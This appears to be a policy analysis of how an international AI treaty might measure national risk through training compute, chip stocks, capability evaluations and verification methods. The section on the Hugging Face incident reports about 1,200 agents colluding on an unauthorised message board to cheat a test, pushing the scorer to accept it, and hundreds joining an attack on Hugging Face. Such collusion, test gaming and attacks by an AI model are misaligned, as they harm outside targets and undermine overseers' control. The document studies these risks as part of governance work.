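Ten models are too few to measure the relationship precisely, and errors in the compute estimates probably make it look weaker than it is. The comparison also includes developers with different methods, whereas scaling laws describe what happens when a developer keeps its methods and adds compute. Grok 3 and Grok 4 have a large effect on the result, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that both were inefficient for their size. But a treaty would also compare countries whose developers use different methods, and a country's largest training run could come from an inefficient developer.

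The EU's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but excludes five of the later models, all of which score at least nine points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A threshold that rose with the largest run would exclude even more. For example, a threshold set at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would exclude every Chinese model in the table.

Compute is a better guide to which country leads. In 2025, the United States had both the largest known run and the highest score, although the two belonged to different companies. Compute was a less reliable guide in 2024. Known records put China almost level with the United States in compute that year, but Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American.

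### Seven months behind

Over the same period, Chinese models trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. At the end of 2024, the largest Chinese training runs were about two years behind the largest runs elsewhere in compute. The two comparisons use slightly different groups of countries, but they suggest that training compute makes China look more than three times as far behind as it is in capability.

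Dividing duties by largest training run would have given China only 3% of the burden in 2025, although its best models could do roughly what the best American models could do about half a year earlier.

One reason for the difference is algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that produce more capability from the same compute. Kimi K2 Thinking scores 19 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Better methods help explain why old compute records stop indicating high capability, but they are a weaker explanation for why China stays close, because American developers can use them too. Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute invent such methods faster, since testing new ideas takes a lot of compute. Those developers can still copy new methods fairly quickly. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, and some used several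 times less training compute.

Epoch considers distillation the most convincing explanation for how developers with less compute might keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1 into another model. The evidence on how much compute distillation saves is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation among other techniques, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold, but by less than a factor of ten.

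Distilled models also lose some ability, especially small ones. On GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation also depends on access to a better model. If American companies stopped releasing their best models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, and the capability gap could grow even if neither country's training runs changed in size.

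Post-training can also raise a model's score considerably. Epoch lists the same compute for the April and July versions of Qwen3-235B, but the July version, which Alibaba trained to reason at length, scores six points higher. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. Their rule counts only pre-training compute, which spares developers from reporting every fine-tuned version. Under that rule, a state's score for its largest training run could stay the same while its models became much more capable.

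### Tests of dangerous abilities

General benchmarks include a lot of mathematics and ordinary programming, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is dangerous. Tests of hacking and biology are more relevant. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has the longest public series of such tests.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of 2023 could do cyber tasks suitable for someone with less than a year of experience. In 2025, models began to complete tasks that usually require more than ten years of experience. The length of cyber tasks that models could finish alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.

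Models from American companies have been the first to achieve the most difficult results. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations of a full, multi-step cyberattack, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This fits the claim that new dangerous capabilities appear first in the country with the largest training runs. It doesn't confirm that they appear in the largest runs themselves, because neither company has published its training compute.

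Others then caught up faster than the size of their training runs would suggest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese models that anyone can download and modify, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models through most of 2025, the delay was six to ten months. V4-Pro's pre-training took less than half as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three years earlier.

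A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on attacks against known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but failed the hardest levels and finished far behind the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. Epoch has a similar concern that distilled models in general may do well on the benchmarks their developers focused on and worse elsewhere. If that is right, ECI understates how far behind the followers are on the tasks that matter most for catastrophic risk, and the much larger gap in compute is less misleading than it seems.

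AISI reports that models first matched its experts on open-ended biology questions in 2024 and have since beaten them by up to 60%. Models now also do better than experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a test of such troubleshooting in which a leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly and experts 22.1%. The paper warns that a model may have seen similar questions in training. Even a perfect score would not show that an untrained person could make a biological weapon with the model's help.

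Some of this knowledge is available in models from much smaller runs. OpenAI tested the worst that people might do with its open gpt-oss model, which was trained with less than a quarter of GPT-4's compute. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that versions trained to be as capable as possible in biology did very well on written questions but fell short on other tests. A large run may therefore matter less for written knowledge than for harder biological tasks, though results from one model are not enough to establish that.

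The best evidence that dangerous capability grows with scale comes from comparisons within one family of models, where the developer's methods are similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examines Meta's Llama-3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 and finds that larger versions are more dangerous than smaller ones once someone removes their safeguards. The study covers only these two families, and it estimates dangerous ability partly from harmless questions, so it would overstate the ability of a model that knew less about dangerous subjects than about harmless ones.

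Very small models can already cause other kinds of harm. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, analysed more than 5,000 open language models and found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year. He then estimated the computing power needed for schemes such as voice-cloning fraud and disinformation campaigns, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten old Nvidia V100 chips, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for every scheme he studied.

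Puri's result matters less for a treaty on catastrophic risk, because none of these schemes would cause mass death. He also measures the chips needed to run a model, not the compute needed to train it, and he acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for every scheme. The trend is still a warning, because if the models needed for dangerous biology or hacking shrink at a similar rate, the largest run will stop being a useful guide to those risks soon after the first model gains these capabilities.

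Capability also doesn't determine how easily people can misuse a model. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and found that models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted misuse. Some of the protection came from filters outside the model, which silently dropped up to 78.6% of requests. These filters only work when people use the model through the developer's service, and someone who downloads an open model can run it without them. Kimi K3 had little protection to begin with, since it helped the testers develop attacks without objecting.

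### From the first dangerous model to the next

A state with much larger training runs than any other will probably be the first to develop a model with a new dangerous ability. For some months, it may also be the only state whose developers could lose control of such a model or have it stolen. That is a good reason to give that state earlier and stricter duties to test models, secure them and warn other governments. Compute is useful for assigning these duties because a government can know how much a run will use before training begins.

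The size of a state's largest training run is a much weaker measure of how much danger the state adds afterwards. Suppose a company in country A trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP that can carry out serious cyberattacks, and keeps it behind strong safeguards. Seven months later, a company in country B reaches the same ability with 10^25 FLOP and lets anyone download the model. A's score on this measure is 50 times B's, but B's company has made the ability available to every criminal whom A's company would have refused.

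B's release could also add less danger than its score suggests. If software companies spent those seven months using A's model to find and fix flaws in their software, B's model would have fewer left to exploit. Neither outcome depends on the size of B's run. A third country that has trained nothing, and so scores zero, could download B's model and use it for attacks. The harm it could do would depend partly on how many copies its chips could run.

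## Which risks depend on the chips a country holds or adds?

What a country could do next depends more on its chips than on its largest training run, which shows what one developer has already done. A country with enough chips can train a large model at short notice or run many copies of existing models, and its purchases may lead rivals to buy more. None of this would change the country's largest-training-run figure until a developer there completed a larger run.

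### A large run at short notice

The term breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, where it means how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. For a training run, it follows from the formula for training compute:

breakout time = size of the run ÷ (chips assigned × rated speed × utilisation)

Suppose a state holds 1.9 million H100e, which is close to the estimates of China's stock at the end of 2025 that include smuggled chips. It assigns 10% of them to one run for 90 days and achieves 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic:

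190,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP

That matches the estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run. The state could do this without buying any chips, while the other 90% of its stock kept serving customers. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, using the chips for 90 days would cost $0.6 to $1.2 billion, which many governments could afford.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only what it names.

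| Case | Compute in 90 days, FLOP | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 5.1 × 10^26 | 88 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.0 × 10^27 | 44 days |
| Huawei 910C chips, at the speed DeepSeek measured | 4.0 × 10^26 | 111 days |
| One site with 130,000 H100e | 3.5 × 10^26 | 129 days |
| 15% utilisation | 2.2 × 10^26 | 205 days |
| One site of 130,000 H100e, 910C chips and 15% utilisation | 1.2 × 10^26 | 380 days |

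Networking is the weakest point of the example, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. At the end of 2025, Alibaba's site in Zhangbei would have needed 253 days to match Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that the site doubled to 130,000 H100e in January 2026, which cut the time to 129 days but added less than 4% to China's stock. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger has just 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in the United States.

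A state could try to train a model on chips at distant sites, but this has worked only for small models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised run reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model. A hundred data centres with 19,000 H100e each are therefore less dangerous for training a leading model than one with 1.9 million, even though the installed stock is the same.

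Slower chips make networking harder because more of them have to be connected to match the same performance. Tom's Hardware reports that an H100 is 3.3 to 6.69 times as fast as Nvidia's H20 in the number formats AI uses, depending on the measure. Replacing 190,000 H100s would therefore take between 630,000 and 1.3 million H20s if performance grew in proportion to the number of chips. In a large cluster it grows more slowly, so even more H20s would be needed.

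The example also covers only the final run. OpenAI spent about a tenth of its research compute budget on final runs in 2024. A state that needed the same proportion of experiments would have to use all 1.9 million H100e for 90 days, instead of 10% of them. It could skip most of the experiments if it had copied a working method.

### How large does the run have to be?

Breakout time means little until negotiators choose a run size. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI agreements, describes a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. If that amount is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a state with 10,000 H100e would need more than four and a half years to reach it, so its stock is of little concern. If better methods make the same ability possible with 10^25 FLOP, the same state would need 33 days. Chip stock would then no longer distinguish dangerous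 states from harmless ones, because dozens of countries could hold 10,000 H100e.

Some proposals therefore set very low limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would monitor training runs above 10^22 FLOP, which it says 16 H100s could complete in about a week. That estimate is right for 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation, but in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% the run would take three weeks. At that slower rate, the 16 chips would need almost 2,900 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. The low limit makes sense only if runs much smaller than Grok 4's may become dangerous.

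### Breakout time can shrink during a pause

A treaty might stop developers from improving their models while cloud companies keep installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what would happen if one of two rivals then cheated. The follower starts six months behind the leader. It can advance by picking up what the leader already knows, which closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month, or through its own research. The speed of that research grows with the square root of the follower's research compute, so four times the compute doubles the speed.

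If the follower broke the pause on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it broke the pause after two years, the capability gap would be the same, but it would have far more chips and would need only 5.7 months.

If a follower can catch up faster, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive for both sides after about 19 months. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, this would happen after 11 months. A follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, so the agreement would never be worth its cost without cheaper monitoring.

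These dates come from invented payoffs and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The assumption that compute doubles every six months, and so quadruples each year, is also on the high side, since the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. Catching up may not be enough to win, either. If the leader resumed on schedule after three years, it would still reach the model's most advanced level first, so cheating helps only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

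The direction of the effect is more believable than the dates. Two countries could both comply fully while the time they have to react to cheating shrinks every month, and only a count of their chips would reveal this. But even in this model, copying the leader matters more than chips. Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader adds 2.9 months to its catch-up time, while halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months.

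### How many agents could a country run?

After training a model, developers can run as many copies of it as their chips allow. An AI agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or programming environment. A country with more chips can run more agents at once, whether or not it trained the model.

An Anthropic experiment gives a rough idea of the cost. In April 2026, the company described nine agents that worked in parallel on an open problem in AI safety research. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings in a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. They closed 97% of the performance gap they were assigned, compared with 23% for two human researchers working for a week.

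The agents cost $22.50 an hour each, which would pay for 7.5 to 15 H100s at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. On this basis, a country with 1.9 million H100e could run 127,000 to 253,000 research agents at once.

Agents that mostly read and write need much less. Running a trained model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Suppose each agent uses Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, and processes 50 tokens a second on chips at 10% utilisation:

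agents per H100 = (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.1) ÷ (2 × 1.04 × 10^11 × 50) ≈ 9.5

The same country could then run 18 million agents. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 100, probably because the research agents spent much of their compute on experiments and because the $18,000 may reflect retail prices. Running even one agent also requires enough chips to hold the model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 35 H100s, though many agents can share it.

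Nobody can reliably estimate how many agents a stock of chips can run, but comparing countries is easier. If two countries run the same model on the same kind of task, the one with eight times as many chips can run about eight times as many agents.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

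Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours they had a method that worked across the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined.

Compute affected how the agents organised themselves. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget and passed its work to a new agent that had more. The new agent then assigned jobs to the others. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in the test, so only a small share of them found the board.

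The attack is good evidence that large groups of agents can do harm together without anyone asking them to, but it is weaker evidence for counting national chip stocks. On the two estimates above, 1,200 agents would need between 130 and 18,000 H100s, and even the higher figure is less than 1% of 1.9 million. Many companies have that many chips, in countries that would not rank near the top under any treaty.

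A large stock of chips would matter more if an attacker wanted to hit many targets at once. A country with 1.9 million H100e could run at least 100 groups of that size, and defenders might cope with one but not with 100. It is unknown whether harm grows this way. Many of the groups might find the same flaw, which defenders could fix everywhere after the first attack.

### Would chips limit AI research done by AI?

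Most arguments for counting the whole stock depend on the possibility that AI agents will do most AI research. Developers are already moving in that direction. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and run more experiments as a result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that on one benchmark, AI systems could reproduce the results of published research papers about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the task 15 months later.

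Today an AI company needs both skilled researchers and chips. If agents could replace the researchers, chips would run both the agents and their experiments, and a company with twice the chips could run twice as many of each. gentic.news, a technology news site, summarises Anthropic's most extreme scenario as one in which AI builds its own successors at a pace that depends on compute. In that scenario, the country with the most chips could pull ahead quickly, and its agents might change AI systems faster than people could check them.

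Research may not speed up in proportion to chips. If the square-root rule in Gan's model is right, a country with eight times as many chips as its rival would do research only about 2.8 times as fast, assuming equally good models. Duties proportional to chip stock would then exaggerate the difference in research speed. But the rule is an assumption, and nobody has measured whether it holds for research done entirely by AI.

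People may also remain the slowest part of the process. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, so running more agents would add to the code waiting for review. A company could get more research out of its chips by reviewing less, but that would make the research more dangerous.

Others worry that compute might not be a limit at all. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI can automate AI research, breakout times could be very short even with limited compute, and that countries might have to delete such systems as well as restrict chips. Commenters also disagreed about this in response to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. One expected researchers to find a learning method so efficient that it would run on modest hardware.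 Another replied, without giving a source, that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale compute. If the first commenter is right, a small stock of chips would not show that a country poses little risk.

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing data are not good enough to forecast automated AI research, and that they come almost entirely from what companies choose to release. It may be hard to detect a runaway acceleration in AI research in advance, or to rule one out. For this reason, a treaty could count chips as a precaution, even though the acceleration may never happen.

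### Do purchases give earlier warning?

Developers must have chips before they can train a model, so chip purchases should give governments some warning. Sastry and colleagues suggest using public information about compute to estimate what a developer can do now and will be able to do later.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a state that is outside a treaty and has been far behind, then buys enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more will take 12. If the build took four months and training took 90 days, other governments would have about seven months between the purchase and the finished model. Because of these build times, Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before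 they withdraw from the treaty.

A new chip raises additions and stock by the same amount on the same day, so additions give an earlier signal only if the treaty counts them when a company sells the chips and counts stock when the chips start running, typically one or two quarters later. Additions make a change easier to notice. If a country with 1 million H100e raises its yearly purchases from 200,000 to 600,000, its additions triple while its stock grows by 60%. Anyone with last year's stock figure could calculate the additions by subtraction.

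Epoch AI's data show that xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis doubled from 100,000 to 200,000 H100e by February 2025, almost five months before xAI released Grok 4. At that size, the site could have completed the model's training run in 84 days. But the extra 100,000 H100e were only about 1% of what the United States added that year, too little to notice in the national total. Data on national additions would have shown only a general build-up, while data on individual sites could have pointed to xAI.

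The same purchase would stand out in a smaller country, but so would false alarms. Steptoe, a law firm, describes Chinese companies ordering chips early to stockpile them before new export controls. A government that looked only at additions could have mistaken the rush of imports before the H20 licence rule for a sudden push to train a much larger model.

Breakout also depends on the chips a country already has. A country that bought no chips for a year would score zero on additions but could still start the run in the example immediately.

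### Do purchases provoke rivals?

A race would itself be dangerous if companies cut back on safety tests to keep up. Governments show signs of seeing chips in competitive terms. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the country that leads in deploying compute worldwide will have critical leverage over the rules for its use. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* says American policy combined a push for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) with export controls meant to slow China down. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* estimates that the United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed for the most advanced AI, and finds that other governments have responded by funding their own projects.

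This evidence shows that governments react to who has chips, but not that a rise in one country's yearly purchases makes another country buy more. The United States introduced its first controls in October 2022, before AI chip sales surged in 2023, so it was responding to what China might do with chips rather than to a jump in Chinese orders.

Companies also buy chips to meet customer demand. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April the company signed new deals for chips with Amazon, Google and the cloud company CoreWeave. Such growth would have increased American chip additions even if China had no AI industry. A rival government may still see the increase as a threat, since it can't tell from the total whether the chips will serve customers or train a more powerful model.

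### Most chips do ordinary work

The main objection to counting all chips is that few of them are used for anything dangerous. More than half are probably used outside the five leading developers, to recommend videos, generate images, run small companies' software and serve cloud customers. A country could have a huge stock of chips because its people spend a lot of time on social media.

However, companies can switch chips from one use to another. The recommendation systems behind Instagram are large transformers, like language models. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that in mid-2025 Meta divided its chips about equally between such systems and its most advanced AI. Epoch thinks the balance may have moved towards advanced AI after Mark Zuckerberg made it a priority late that year. Meta could make that change internally, without buying more chips or telling any government.

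Rental contracts can move chips between companies almost as easily. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has a quarter as much compute as Anthropic used at the end of 2025, and it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 56 days. The deal changed neither America's stock of chips nor its yearly additions.

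Colossus 1 is an easy case, though, because xAI built it for advanced AI, with all the chips in one place, and it went from one leading developer to another. Chips that serve users are often spread over many smaller sites, which makes them less useful for one large training run. They would still be useful for running agents, which don't need to exchange results as quickly as the chips in a training run do. The objection is therefore strongest against counting civilian chips because of breakout, and much weaker against counting them because of the risk from large numbers of agents.

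Reassigning chips would also interrupt the services that run on them. Few governments would shut down their country's cloud companies to train a model, but the state in the example above needed only 10% of its stock. In a country where the stock nearly triples each year, companies could supply that share from a few weeks' deliveries without taking chips from existing customers.

### What the Gulf states' purchases imply

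The United Arab Emirates may soon provide a test of these arguments. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE, owned by the Emirati company G42, to have 250,000 H100 equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028. In 67 days, the first stage alone could perform as much computation as Grok 4's training run used.

The Emirates have no leading model. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, which Hooker found to be worse than a much smaller Meta model. That suggests the country has lacked good methods more than chips, and breakout requires both. If the government took over the site, it could start a very large training run, but the resulting model might be mediocre.

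OpenAI will be the site's main user, and it has the methods that Emirati developers lack. An American company may therefore make the most dangerous use of these chips, in a building the Emirates control. G42 also uses chips in the United States. Epoch AI lists both G42 and Anthropic as users of the Lake Mariner data centre in New York State.

American officials have evidently seen AI chips in some countries as a risk even if the chips' owners had never trained a leading model. A rule from January 2025, since withdrawn, capped exports of AI chips to most countries, including the Gulf states, and required American cloud companies to keep at least half of their computing capacity at home. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* infers that one aim was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and among trusted partners.

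Running agents takes much less skill than training a model. Anyone with enough chips can download Kimi K3 and run many copies of it. By the estimate above, 250,000 H100e could support more than 2 million agents that mostly read and write. Under the training-run measure, the Emirates would have almost no duties to secure those chips or check who uses them.

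## How can each measure be gamed, and what can inspectors check?

Once a state's duties depend on a number, its government and companies have a reason to make that number smaller. Buying fewer chips would also reduce the danger, but they could lower the number without reducing the danger by finishing a model in a neighbouring country, leaving imports unrecorded or buying chips a year early. Most real cases so far involve companies getting around American export controls, not states avoiding treaty duties, but the same methods would work for both.

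### Training runs that look smaller than they are

A developer can shrink a training run on paper by defining it narrowly. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven rules to prevent this:

1. Count all the compute and money that a developer spends on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out what went into open resources that already existed.
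3. Leave out work whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the rules regularly.

These rules are meant for governments that regulate companies, so a treaty that compares states would have to adapt them. For example, suppose three companies in one country each do a third of the training for a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and each passes its result on as an open model. If each counts only its own share, the country's largest run appears to be only 10^26 FLOP. Casper and colleagues would treat companies with a formal agreement as one developer, and would still count that developer's own open releases from, for example, the previous six months. Companies without a formal agreement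 could still avoid the threshold. A treaty could close that gap by counting all the compute used in the country to train the final model, whichever company supplied it.

A developer could also spread one run over several cloud companies. Heim and colleagues propose that each provider estimate how much compute each customer has used, which would help reveal customers who train a model in stages with different providers. Each provider would have to watch only the few customers who can use enough chips to train a leading model. Someone would still have to compare the providers' reports, probably an international body for runs that cross borders.

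Post-training is easy to leave out because some existing proposals exclude it on purpose. Epoch AI's figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 40% more than for K2's pre-training. If post-training explains the difference, a rule that counted only pre-training would miss more than a quarter of the total. The first of the seven rules would count post-training, along with model-generated training data and abandoned versions of the model. Basic research that later helps several models would be harder to classify, and Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will stay unclear.

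Casper and colleagues' third rule creates a loophole, because developers could label ordinary improvements as safety work. They would therefore make developers justify each exemption in the itemised report. The sixth rule lets auditors check cost as well as compute. A developer that reduced one figure would often raise the other, because data written by people costs a lot of money but uses no compute, while data generated by a model is cheap but uses a lot of compute.

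### How should a treaty count distillation?

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude by collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected more than 13 million of them, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale*. The Decoder's *Anthropic accuses Deepseek, Moonshot, and MiniMax of stealing Claude's AI data* reports Anthropic's figures for the other two, at least 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had also harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

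Casper and colleagues would count the compute behind queries that a developer makes to another company's model. For MiniMax, that would hardly change the total. If Claude uses 100 billion parameters for each token, a number chosen only for illustration, then producing the roughly 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have collected took

2 × 10^11 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is less than 1% of the pre-training compute for Kimi K2. MiniMax benefited from the much larger amount of compute Anthropic had used to train Claude.

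A treaty could add the parent model's training compute to the score of the developer that copies it. Epoch estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the score of a developer that distilled it into a model the size of K2 would rise twelvefold. But that run would already count toward the United States' score, and China would get the same score whether its developer had copied a lot from Claude or very little. Adding the parent's compute only when both models come from the same country would be more reasonable. The treaty would then have to cover foreign distillation separately, for example by requiring companies to report large-scale copying of their models. Anthropic competes with the three developers it accused, so other governments would want to see the account records themselves.

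Casper and colleagues' main example of in-house distillation is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from R1, but V3's widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out R1's compute. The released R1 was built on V3, so V3's teacher must have been an earlier version of R1. If that version's post-training took as much compute as the released R1's, including it would raise V3's total compute by about 18%. Leaving out the teacher's compute matters more when the teacher is far larger than the student.

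### Training abroad and keeping quiet

According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to train AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centres there. They planned to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports. Tom's Hardware adds that the engineers' company had done this before, renting the servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. After Singapore tightened its controls, the Malaysian data-centre company asked its client to register in Malaysia instead.

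If the treaty credited runs by location, these would be Malaysia's. If it credited them to the country where the developer was registered, the earlier ones would be Singapore's and the later ones Malaysia's. They would count as China's only if the treaty credited them to the parent company's country. The data-centre company evidently knew where its client came from, so requiring it to report the parent company of every large customer would have revealed the arrangement. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025), an incident database entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official view, describes the practice as circumventing export controls. But Epoch AI notes that American rules generally allow Chinese customers to use chips abroad through the cloud, subject to restrictions on the user and the purpose. A treaty would therefore need its own reporting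 rule.

A developer could also train a model in its own country and never announce it. The best check available now is that many people would have to keep the secret. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 listed contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They suggest that inspectors meet employees regularly in private, that employees be able to see some of what their employer has declared, and that whistleblowers be rewarded. Such programmes need no new technology, but a state could limit a secret project to a small group that it watches closely. That group could become even smaller as AI takes over more of the engineering.

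### Can inspectors tell what a chip has been doing?

Inspectors would rather not depend on informants. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system in which the chips keep records:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
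3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and check that the developer's records would reproduce them.
4. Chip makers' records tell inspectors which chips exist, so that nobody can leave some out of the sample.

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in an undeclared run. If the run uses a share q of all the chips, and 95% of those chips have saved a fingerprint in the past month, the number of inspections a year that gives a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end is roughly

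inspections = 2.3 ÷ (0.95 × q).

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10, because the inspectors accept a one in ten chance of missing every chip in the run. Using Shavit's method with the end-of-2025 stocks gives these numbers for a run that lasts a year:

| Chips to inspect | Run of 10^25 FLOP | Run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| China's, 1.7 million H100e | 13,000 a year | 260 a year |
| The world's, 20 million H100e | 153,000 a year | 3,100 a year |

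The calculation treats every chip as an H100 running at full speed. Real runs use their chips less fully, so they need more of them and are easier to catch. The guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the stated size, because a fingerprint from the first half of a run doesn't prove that the run went over the limit. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. Monitoring the world for runs of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 150 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 in 2021.

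Suitable chips are therefore much harder to find than inspectors. Shavit warns that many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and that governments may be unable to upgrade or even locate them. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips could withstand a determined state. Intel reported 55 flaws in 2024 across its own and AMD's versions of the relevant technology. If the built-in features proved inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

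### What electricity use can show

Sensors outside the chips would avoid that expense because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Training makes a chip's power use rise and fall in a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 as it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their method distinguished between training, ordinary use of a model and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it.

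*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that flags any departure from a recording of an H200 doing only permitted work, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. In the test, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. An operator who corrupts the reference recording can make the monitor miss hidden training without any sign of failure. Inspectors will notice if the recording leaves out some permitted work, because the monitor will raise constant alarms. They can also test the monitor by running known training on the chip, but this doesn't expose every kind of corruption.

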